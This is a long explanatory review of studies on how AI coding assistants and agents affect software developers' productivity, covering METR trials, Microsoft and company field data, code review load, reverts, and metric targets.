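
The coin toss properly randomizes the tasks she submits, and the trial correctly estimates a saving of 5% on them. Across all her work, however, AI saves 18.5%. Recruiting a thousand more developers who behave as she does would only narrow the confidence interval around 5%.

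The error grows if she withholds her longest tasks, as the developer with the 20-hour issues did. If each of the 30 withheld tasks takes two hours by hand, all her work takes 130 hours without AI and 96.5 with it. AI then saves her about 26% of her time, but the trial still measures a saving of only 5%.

Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they held back tasks, but the number of tasks held back is unknown. METR thinks it was a minority, which limits the bias, and that its measured gains are probably lower bounds. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the hardest tasks when they cannot use AI, the tasks they do finish without it will be quicker on average, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

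Recording time also became harder, because developers worked on other things while an agent ran. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, 40 minutes on an unrelated task while it works, and 10 minutes checking the result. She could honestly report either the full hour or the 20 minutes she spent on the agent's task. Some developers also told METR that the quality of the code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI.

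### Other ways to measure the gain

METR is redesigning the experiment, but each design it has considered has a drawback. It could assign whole developers, instead of single tasks, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but more people would refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. It could set the same tasks for everyone, as Peng and colleagues did with their JavaScript server, but the work would be less realistic. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept random assignment.

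Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, tried a cheaper method that doesn't require volunteers to give up AI. METR (2026) published her analysis in February. It covers 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over one month. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. Deng divided this estimate by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed a message as time spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

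Deng regards these ratios as rough upper limits on the productivity gain. Staff used Claude Code where they expected it to help, and some of the work would not have been worth doing by hand. One staff member judged that this was true of 3.5 of eight pull requests. The language model also tended to give longer estimates than the staff. The gain over a whole workday is also smaller than the gain on coding. If someone codes for four hours with a fourfold gain and spends four hours in meetings, she does the equivalent of 20 hours' work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

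The person with the highest ratio ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng suggests that trials in which people do one task at a time may miss some of AI's benefit, although the extra tasks people fit in by running several agents may be worth less. The true figure therefore probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the result of METR's second trial and the higher one from the transcripts.

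### What METR has published since

Much of METR's later work measures what models can do alone. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

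In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to revise its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

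The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ.

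Another report from November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up research and development at the firm that makes Claude. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached this conclusion. The finding also concerns how quickly models improve, which depends on computing power and research ideas as well as on the hours an engineer needs for a task.

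Capability tests do not settle that question either, partly because their human times are those of people new to the project. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. The maintainers in the first trial would often need far less time on their own code. In these tests, the T from the earlier arithmetic is the newcomer's time.

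They also tend to overstate p, the chance that an engineer can keep the result. Most of the tasks are scored automatically, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when the scoring covers the overall quality of the work. On projects from their own trial, Becker and colleagues found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix but typically left out tests and documentation or broke the project's style rules. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, but the difference between code that passes automatic scoring and code that a maintainer would merge still matters.

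Some work is hard to score. Newsroom America describes an exercise from the November report in which models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Senior engineers make many decisions that are hard to score, such as whether a feature is worth building or whether a design will still suit the project in five years.

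Finally, the tests leave out r, the time a person spends prompting, waiting and checking, because the agent works alone. This time matters more as models improve. Even if the agent never failed (p = 1), an engineer who still had to check every result would save only T − r, where T is the time the work takes without the agent.

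## Who gains more once agents write the code

METR's trials could not show whether experienced engineers gain more from AI than novices, because almost everyone in them was experienced. In the company trials of completion tools, newer and more junior developers appeared to gain the most. Several groups have since studied the work records of thousands of people, many of whom used agents. None of these studies assigned the tools at random, and each defines experience differently.

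### The same engineer in different weeks

In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 software engineers at Microsoft for 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. They compared each engineer's weeks with one another, which removes the effect of lasting differences between engineers, such as skill or role. They sorted the weeks by how often the engineer interacted with Copilot in the code editor, counting suggestions, prompts and acceptances.

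| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of all weeks | Completed pull requests, compared with weeks without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | |
| 1 to 41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42 to 164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

AI use can increase an engineer's output, but a busy week can also increase her AI use. An engineer finishing a large feature types a lot of code, so Copilot shows her many suggestions. She also completes many pull requests, most of which she might have completed without it. Heilman and colleagues therefore held constant the hours engineers spent in code editors and web browsers, which Microsoft records. The 40.5% gain is at equal hours. It leaves out any benefit from finishing the same work in less time, so the researchers think it may understate the full effect.

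Weeks with equal coding hours can still involve different kinds of work. Suppose an engineer codes for 25 hours in each of two weeks. In the first she builds a feature and completes four pull requests. In the second she looks for the cause of an outage and completes two. Building the feature involves more typing, so Copilot makes more suggestions and the first week counts as the heavy Copilot week. Comparing the two weeks would show a 100% gain in pull requests even if Copilot had not helped her.

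The researchers ran seven tests of other explanations for the gain. Use of Microsoft's AI assistant in Word, Excel and similar programs hardly predicted pull requests, so a general burst of enthusiasm for AI is an unlikely cause. An engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1% to 2% more pull requests from teammates, which weighs against shared deadlines as the cause. The gain was largest, at 70%, for changes to seven or more files, so engineers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

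Another test showed that engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot heavily. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that engineers were not writing more by reviewing less, but an engineer having a productive week would show the same pattern. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out easier tasks or bursts of motivation as explanations.

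Copilot in the editor included an agent by then, as well as completion and chat, but the study does not separate these uses or group the engineers by experience.

### Job level and time at the firm

A second Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), examined the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers direct by typing in a terminal. Engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 merged an estimated 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they otherwise would have, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The estimate of what they would otherwise have merged is based on the records of colleagues who never used either tool. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, close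 to the expected zero. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those older tools.

The researchers compared weeks in which an engineer used an agent on three days with weeks in which the same engineer used none. Mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more pull requests in the agent weeks, and junior engineers and senior managers had larger gains. People with five to 15 years at Microsoft merged 21.5% more, and those with the shortest and longest time at the firm had larger gains. Newcomers had also gained more in the Copilot trials, but the earlier Microsoft trial had estimated a small loss for the longest-serving staff.

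The figures at both ends of this pattern have weaknesses. The largest gain was among people in their first year, who merge more code every month anyway as they learn the job. The researchers excluded anyone with less than six months at Microsoft but still distrust the figure. Managers probably merge few pull requests to begin with, so a few more make a large percentage increase. Junior engineers were also somewhat less likely than mid-level ones to try Copilot CLI, and those who did may have been unusually keen.

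Some of the engineers expected a different result. Murphy-Hill and colleagues collected 609 survey responses from people who had attended an internal event on agents. One thought the tools suited senior developers, who can break work into pieces and check the output. The same respondent doubted that juniors could use them as well, because they "don't know what they don't know". A principal engineer, near the top of the technical ladder, said a task could need five to ten clarifying prompts and then several more about errors, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes. The engineer spent the waiting time reviewing other people's code or sitting in meetings, duties that junior engineers have fewer of.

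In data from DX, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, engineers at staff level and above who used AI daily were saving more time than any other group at the end of 2025. Three months later, Engineering Enablement's *AI Impact Report* (2026), which DX publishes, put junior daily users ahead, with 4.9 hours a week against 4.8 for the staff-level group. DX had enlarged its data by more than 40% in between, so the change in ranking may come from the new companies. The figures suggest that the two groups save about the same amount of time, and He and colleagues found similar gains across job levels at the firm they studied.

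### Years of practice

Two studies that measure experience in years found that more experienced developers gain more. One is *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), the study that Corvinus University announced. The researchers trained a program to recognise Python functions that AI had written. Their human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable models existed. To make matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write new code from the description. They then ran the program on more than 30 million GitHub commits made by about 160,000 developers between 2019 and 2024.

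By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who went from using no AI to that level made 3.6% more commits per quarter than they had before. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, but Daniotti and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for early-career developers. Newcomers to GitHub nevertheless used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the longest-standing users.

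"Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti says in *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, the announcement of the study by his institute, the Complexity Science Hub. That claim is stronger than the evidence, because a real effect can be too small to detect. The program that tells AI code from human code also makes mistakes, which blur the difference between heavy and light users and pull every estimate towards zero. If it makes more mistakes on beginners' code, it would hide more of their gain. The researchers' estimates rose substantially when they corrected for such errors in general.

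The data end in December 2024, before most developers had used an agent, so the finding cannot show that agents reversed the early pattern. It conflicts with the company trials, which tested the same generation of tools, perhaps because commits to public Python projects are a different kind of output from pull requests at work.

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied agents directly in 2025, with data from the code editor Cursor. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that he compared 24 organisations that already used Cursor with eight that did not, before and after Cursor made its agent the default. Merged pull requests rose by 39% relative to the comparison group, and the share of changes that teams reverted did not clearly change. The comparison group is small, and the estimate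 is for whole organisations, so it does not show which of their engineers gained.

Sarkar's evidence on experience is about how often people accept the agent's code. Across a much larger group of Cursor users, each additional 6.6 years of work experience was associated with an acceptance rate about 6% higher. If the average developer accepts 50 of every 100 proposals, someone with 6.6 more years would accept about 53. Juniors, however, accepted completion suggestions at a higher rate.

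In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Cursor's own account of the study, Oskar Schulz suggests that experienced developers may direct agents better, be more confident that they can check the result, or assign better-defined tasks. Only the first and third explanations would mean that the agent produced better work. Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of success, because designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did and were unlikely to be better judges of it.

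For each additional 6.6 years of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask the agent for a plan before any code. More experienced developers were also slightly less likely to ask for an explanation of code. People who planned first accepted more of what the agent wrote. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, quotes Sarkar as suggesting that programming may be moving from typing towards "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents". *Sharp Tools* (2025) describes a smaller study in which developers resolved about half of the issues they took on with an agent. Those who worked through an issue in steps did better than those who handed it over in a single request.

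### Familiar projects and unfamiliar languages

Familiarity with the codebase seems to affect what people hand to an agent. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) collected 9,427 closed pull requests on GitHub that developers had made with Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot or OpenAI's Codex by August 2025. They scored each developer by the share of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and called roughly the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral.

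Core developers used agents mainly for documentation and tests. Peripheral developers spread their requests evenly over bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests, and a few used agents very heavily. Core developers more consistently waited for the project's automatic checks to pass before merging, while peripheral developers more often merged without running any. In review, core developers were more likely to propose a different solution, and peripheral developers commented more on how the code was organised.

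This division of labour would make sense if core developers keep the work that depends on unwritten knowledge of the project, as METR's maintainers had reason to do. It does not show who saved more time, because Cynthia and colleagues looked only at pull requests made with agents. Most of the agents' work needed no repair by either group's standards, and developers accepted 74% of these pull requests unchanged.

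An engineer who knows one project well may be a beginner in a new language. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 GitHub developers over 28 months. They dated each person's adoption of Claude Code by the first commit that named Claude as co-author, and compared adopters with people who adopted later. Before adoption, developers worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month (below one because in some months they wrote no code). In the month of adoption, that number rose by 2.5. Developers also started about 1.2 additional languages that they had never used before in the data, roughly four times the usual rate.

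About two-thirds of the increase remained when Quispe and Xu removed every commit that named Claude, so the result is not just a count of the agent's own commits. The increase in new languages was concentrated among specialists. Developers who had worked in few languages began using two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who had worked in more.

As with busy weeks, a third factor may explain the link. A Python programmer who has decided to write an application in Rust may install Claude Code because she doesn't know Rust. Her project then explains both why she adopted the tool and why she started using a new language. Quispe and Xu accept that they can't rule this out, and describe their estimates as associations. They also claim only that adopters deliver working code in a new language such as Rust, not that they could write it unaided.

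### Missing knowledge or better judgement

There are two main explanations of who should gain. The first is that AI supplies knowledge a person lacks, so those who know least gain most. This matches both the formula in which AI closes part of the gap between a worker and the hardest problem and the specialists who started writing in new languages. The second is that an agent writes the code and leaves people to specify the task and check the result, which experienced engineers do better. Quispe and Xu cite a theoretical model by the economists Ide and Talamàs that allows for both, in which AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable workers when it works autonomously and the least knowledgeable when it only assists.

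The earlier formula for METR's slowdown, r + (1 − p)T for the expected time with an agent, can represent both explanations. Knowledge of the project lowers T, which leaves less time to save. Skill in specifying and checking raises p and lowers r. The first two rows below show the newcomer and the maintainer from that invented example, and the third shows the maintainer with more skill at using the agent.

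| Person | By hand (T) | Prompting and checking (r) | Chance of a usable result (p) | Expected time with the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 120 min | 30 min | 0.5 | 90 min | −25% |
| Maintainer, no better at directing the agent | 45 min | 30 min | 0.5 | 52.5 min | +17% |
| Maintainer, better at directing the agent | 45 min | 10 min | 0.8 | 19 min | −58% |

In percentage terms, the skilled maintainer gains more than twice as much as the newcomer because she writes clearer requests and spots faults sooner. Which of them gains more therefore depends on how much an engineer's experience of writing code helps in directing an agent.

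The difference shrinks as agents improve. If the result is always usable (p = 1), the newcomer saves 90 of her 120 minutes, or 75%, and the better maintainer saves 35 of her 45, or 78%. With savings this close, small changes could reorder rankings by job level from one quarter to the next, much as DX's rankings changed.

A newcomer can also cut r by checking less. If she spends five minutes checking the agent's code instead of 30, she finishes sooner and completes more pull requests, whether or not the code is sound. That would count as a gain in every study in this section that measures output. The peripheral developers who merged without running checks suggest that this can happen, which makes measured gains among less experienced people harder to trust than equal gains among people who check.

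### A trial with six measures of expertise

None of these records can separate knowledge from judgement, because people who have more of one usually have more of the other. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial, registered in August 2026, designed to separate the two. The researchers assigned 6,806 employees of a large Indian IT services company and expected about 5,000 to attend. Among those in technical jobs, one in five would work without AI, two in five would have Copilot with Claude Haiku, a small model, and two in five would also have the stronger Sonnet and Opus models. Staff from functions such as sales would also take part, always with AI.

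Each participant has two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. All the tasks add features to a company application with unpublished code, and hidden tests score the results. Participants get a full written specification in one block, while in the other they have to work out the requirements from the transcript of an interview with a non-programmer colleague. If judgement about what to ask for matters, it should matter more in the interview block.

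Beforehand, the researchers measure six things about every participant:

- coding knowledge, from a timed test
- years of professional experience
- the share of the working week spent on this kind of coding
- knowledge and use of AI
- fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems
- working memory

They predict that AI will help more where coding knowledge, experience and two general mental abilities are higher, the reverse of the pattern in the early Copilot trials. They also predict that the gain will rise more steeply with the two mental abilities than with coding knowledge and experience.

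Two design choices could sway the answer in opposite directions. Bennett and colleagues dropped every task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt, working from the written specification. The remaining tasks all leave something for a person to add, which favours people who can direct the agent. But scores are capped at full marks, which leaves the best programmers less room to improve. None of the participants has seen the application's code, so the trial cannot test the kind of experience METR's maintainers had from years of work on the same project. The registry entry, last updated on 10 August 2026, contains no results.

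## One company's order to double its output with AI

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. He and colleagues studied the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They do not name the company but describe it as keen on AI, with no cap on spending for AI tools and many recently created repositories.

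### Why the order's date is a poor starting point

The simplest method, comparing output before and after June 2025, would mix the order's effect with those of other changes. The company moved to automated code review at around the same time, and Anthropic released three new models over the following eight months. The order also applied to everyone at once, so there is no exempt group to show what would have happened without it.

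Developers started using AI in different months, some of them before the order. This let He and colleagues use difference-in-differences, comparing how each developer changed after starting with how colleagues who had not started, but faced the same target, changed over the same period. The estimate therefore excludes any response to the order that all developers shared.

Their main model has this form:

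log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month's level + 0.11 × started + 0.025 × log(1 + AI lines)

"Started" is 0 before a developer first uses AI and 1 afterwards. "AI lines" is the number of AI-written lines the developer has accumulated by the end of the previous month. The first coefficient is a one-time jump of about 12% in pull requests, since e to the power 0.11 is 1.12. The second is a gain that grows with use, with about 6% more pull requests for each tenfold increase in accumulated lines.

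In the months before adopters started using AI, their output followed much the same path as their colleagues', which supports the parallel trends assumption. The researchers also checked whether working time or the size and type of pull requests changed in the same month that AI use began.

### Ten months to reach the target

Output barely changed when the order came out. The researchers found a shift of about 10% after June 2025, but it disappeared once they controlled for accumulated AI use. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further with heavier use. At the level of use developers had reached by April 2026, the estimated gain was 1.46 times.

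In that month, the tenth after the order, the company passed its target. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from a monthly average of 21.2 in the first four months of 2025. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by slightly more than the average, so new recruits do not explain the rise. Estimates of how much of the increase came from AI depend on the comparison used.

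| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Merged per engineer, including idle months (the order's own measure) | 2.31 times |
| Opened per active developer | 2.09 times |
| Own past, with one adjustment for the whole period after the order | 1.72 times |
| Own past, adjusted month by month (main estimate) | 1.46 times |
| Average since adoption, against only those who had not yet adopted (two methods) | 1.14 and 1.18 times |

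Most of the gap between 1.46 and 2.09 opened in early 2026, when output rose for both users and non-users of AI. AI could still have caused the rise, through automated reviewers or tools missing from the usage logs. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

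The lower end of that range is uncertain. The two results in the last row of the table come from methods designed for staggered adoption, which never use earlier adopters as the comparison for later ones, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. By early 2026 few people had not yet adopted, so these methods attribute most of that year's growth to a general trend, and He and colleagues argue that they understate a gain that builds with use. That is reasonable, but the part of the 1.46 attributed to accumulated use is only an association, because productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster. The evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

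The heaviest quarter of users opened about three times as many pull requests as before. Average users opened between 5% and 26% more, and light users opened no more than before. The company's spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. Each pull request therefore cost more than ten times as much in AI use, not counting Cursor or anyone's time.

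Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, found that output also rose slowly with AI use at JetBrains, which makes software development tools. They followed 404 engineers for five weeks, comparing their commits with their use of tokens, the units of text by which providers bill for AI. Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. At that rate, a twentyfold rise in tokens, or a little over four doublings, would mean about 50% more commits. This is close to He and colleagues' main estimate, though five weeks of commits are a weak basis for predicting ten months of pull requests. Largely the same engineers used the most tokens each week, so comparing heavy and light users partly means comparing different kinds of engineer.

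### Whether the extra pull requests were extra work

A developer ordered to double a count can do so without achieving more. The timing is evidence against pressure alone explaining the increase, because that effect should have appeared among all developers soon after June 2025. The researchers also looked for specific ways developers could have reached the target with little effort.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. This rules out developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests as the main cause. But the number of files and commits in each pull request stayed the same, so the extra lines could mean that AI writes longer code for the same job.

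Developers could also have picked easier tasks. He and colleagues sorted pull requests by their titles and branch names and estimated how much each type had grown at April 2026 levels of AI use. New features grew 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Maintenance work, such as updating dependencies and documentation, grew 1.9 times, so routine changes did not displace features and fixes. The sorting is rough, and a third of pull requests fitted no category. AI tools also write more regular titles than people do, so some of the apparent growth in features and fixes may come from better labelling.

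Some of the gain came from longer hours. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers estimate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the total gain, but this doesn't include any effect of longer working days. The time between a developer's first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes, though each extra pull request adds a timestamp, which can make the working day look longer.

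These checks make it likely that developers produced more code changes rather than just counting them differently. The researchers had no issue-tracker or release records, so they could not see whether customers got more software.

### Who gained, and in which code

The table shows the estimated rise in pull requests after adoption. The figures come from the less strict model, which gives a company-wide average of 42%, so the differences between rows matter more than the size of each figure.

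| Group | Rise after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Individual contributors | 27% |
| Senior engineers | 42% |
| Staff engineers | 39% |
| Principal engineers | 38% |
| Managers | 86% |
| Work in repositories created since 2022 | 44% |
| Work in older repositories | 12% |

The differences among the four engineering levels could be due to chance. With only 16 principal engineers in the data, a sizeable difference at the top could go undetected. Managers had the largest proportional gains, probably because, as at Microsoft, many had written little code before.

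The age of the code made a clearer difference. Newer repositories gained more than older ones, and the difference is statistically significant. The 12% gain in older repositories is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down maintainers of projects that were ten years old on average. Age itself may not be the obstacle, because the company's newer repositories also used more modern technology, which AI tools may handle better.

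### More code than reviewers could read

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, because there were more active developers and each of them opened more. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The researchers report how the pull requests were reviewed as shares of the total, which don't show how much the number reviewed each way changed. The next table converts those shares into rough counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

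| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewer checked (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody looked at grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Approving a simple change without comment may be sound, but the typical change had become larger, so reviewers had more reason to comment.

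AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests the delay came from waiting rather than extra rework. The company's slowest reviews later sped up, but mainly because more changes skipped human review. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge and 114 at its peak.

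Reviewers at another large software company report the same pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked to compare the present with the time before AI-written code, 60% said they saw oversized pull requests more often and 13% said less often. Similarly, 47% said that reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common, and 19% said they had become less common. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of those invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond.

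Most of those who had used AI to review code thought it made their reviews better and faster. But they found it no easier to keep up with reviews, and if anything slightly harder. Newman and colleagues think this is probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, not because AI makes it harder to keep up. Asked whether reviewing felt less like mentoring than before, 62% agreed and 19% disagreed.

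How much a company loses by replacing human reviewers with AI depends on what the AI misses. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on old pull requests containing bugs that people had later confirmed. On open-source code, the best agent in July 2026 found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. A model from February, closer to what the company could have used during the study, found 47.7%. Results were much worse on private company code, where the bugs more often depended on knowledge of the rest of the project, and worse on large changes. The test can't show whether AI reviewers are better than human ones, because it includes only bugs that people eventually found. Human review had let the bug through in half of the open-source cases, and the best agent caught 64.2% of those.

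### What flat reverts can show

With less human review, the company might have merged more faulty code. He and colleagues found no sign of this in reverts. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and they did not rise as a share of a developer's own pull requests after adoption.

They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after such a change, its developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The difference between these two increases could be due to chance, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect more activity overall rather than repairs to AI-written code.

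This is fair evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If the company had begun merging many changes that visibly broke its product, engineers would have undone them and the revert share would probably have jumped. Slower or less visible damage could occur without changing the figures much.

One reason is that the number of failures can grow even when the failure rate stays flat. If 1% of changes go wrong, 1,000 pull requests bring ten failures and 3,100 bring 31. The company's engineers undid more changes in total by 2026, even though the share of changes they undid fell.

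Reverts also come some time after the changes they undo. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) reports that Linux kernel developers eventually reverted 2.81% of hand-written changes, with a median delay of 60 days. A company that releases often probably finds its faults sooner, but any delay lowers the revert share while output is growing. Suppose engineers always revert 2% of changes, two months after merging them. If they merge 1,000 changes in February and 1,500 in April, they will make 20 reverts in April, or 1.3% of that month's changes. The revert share will have fallen by a third even though the code is no better.

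Engineers also don't revert every faulty change. They may write a fix instead, and bug fixes grew faster than any other type of pull request. Without an issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes corrected old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. Their check on repairs covers only fixes by the original author within two weeks, so it misses fixes by colleagues and faults that surface later.

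The check also relies on titles to recognise a fix, which can mislead. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared ways of classifying later changes to agent-written code. Keyword rules matched human judgments much less closely than language models did. The rules also produced a difference between one agent's code and human code that the human labels did not confirm.

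Pooling all AI-written changes can also hide differences between tools. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that teams in open-source projects reverted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex within 90 days about half as often as those from people. They reverted pull requests from Devin, an agent designed to work unattended, about 1.3 times as often as those from people. The rates for three other agents did not differ clearly from the human rate.

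Finally, reverts reveal little about maintainability, and in open-source projects that adopted Cursor the same research group found lasting growth in complexity.

### When a count becomes a target

When managers reward a number, employees have a reason to raise it by any means. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) saw this happen at a Chinese medical-device company, where they had the text of every query sent to its AI assistant. The company told about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month or eventually face a fine. Of those who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

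The company then cut the target to 100, and its branches applied the change at different times, which gave the researchers a comparison group. The lower target reduced queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. Sales staff sold 7% more.

A pull request is harder to fake than a query, because it has to contain a change and pass review. But the software company loosened review while its target was in force, letting more changes through on an automated review or a silent approval. He and colleagues' tests suggest that crude padding is unlikely, but they cannot show whether engineers neglected work the target did not count, such as design, mentoring or careful review.

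Some technology firms have set targets for how much AI their employees use, and these targets have the weakness that Gong and colleagues documented. Agarwal and colleagues report that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending on AI. Among JetBrains engineers in weeks with similar numbers of commits, the heaviest users consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the lightest. The researchers advise using token counts only for budgeting, if at all.

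An order to produce more can also take away the time people need to learn the tools. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers at a large software company that was pressing its staff to use AI. They chose 27 pairs of teammates with the same manager and job level. In each pair, one developer used Copilot far more often than the other. Over eight weeks, the median frequent user used it on 33 days and the median infrequent user on 5.5.

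After a bad result, frequent users tended to rephrase the request or break up the task, while infrequent users more often gave up. Many developers said that managers now expected faster work, and that the resulting deadlines pushed them back to familiar methods. Miller and colleagues call this the Productivity Pressure Paradox, because the demand for quick gains keeps developers from getting the practice that would produce those gains. They recommend setting aside time for learning and giving demonstrations based on a team's own tasks. Interviews at one company cannot establish that pressure caused the low use. The researchers also counted only Copilot use, so a heavy user of another tool could appear as an infrequent user.

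He and colleagues' results fit this account in one respect, because the gain in pull requests followed how much AI-written code developers had accumulated more closely than how many months had passed since they first used the tools. The company they studied also offered unusually good conditions for practice, with unlimited tool budgets and plenty of new code to work on, so the researchers regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to what an average firm should expect from the same order.

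## More code but little more software across 718 firms

Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, had records of finished work from 718 firms, a kind of data that He and colleagues lacked. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. It covers about 300 million work events by 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. It includes changes to code, progress on Jira issues, meetings, personnel information and the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

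### From lines of code to finished issues

Chen and Stratton dated two events at each firm. One was the adoption of AI assistants, meaning completion tools and chat windows. The other was the adoption of coding agents. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that had adopted a tool with firms that adopted later or not at all. The August 2026 version of their paper gives these estimates:

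| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | No significant change |
| Finished epics | No significant change | No significant change |

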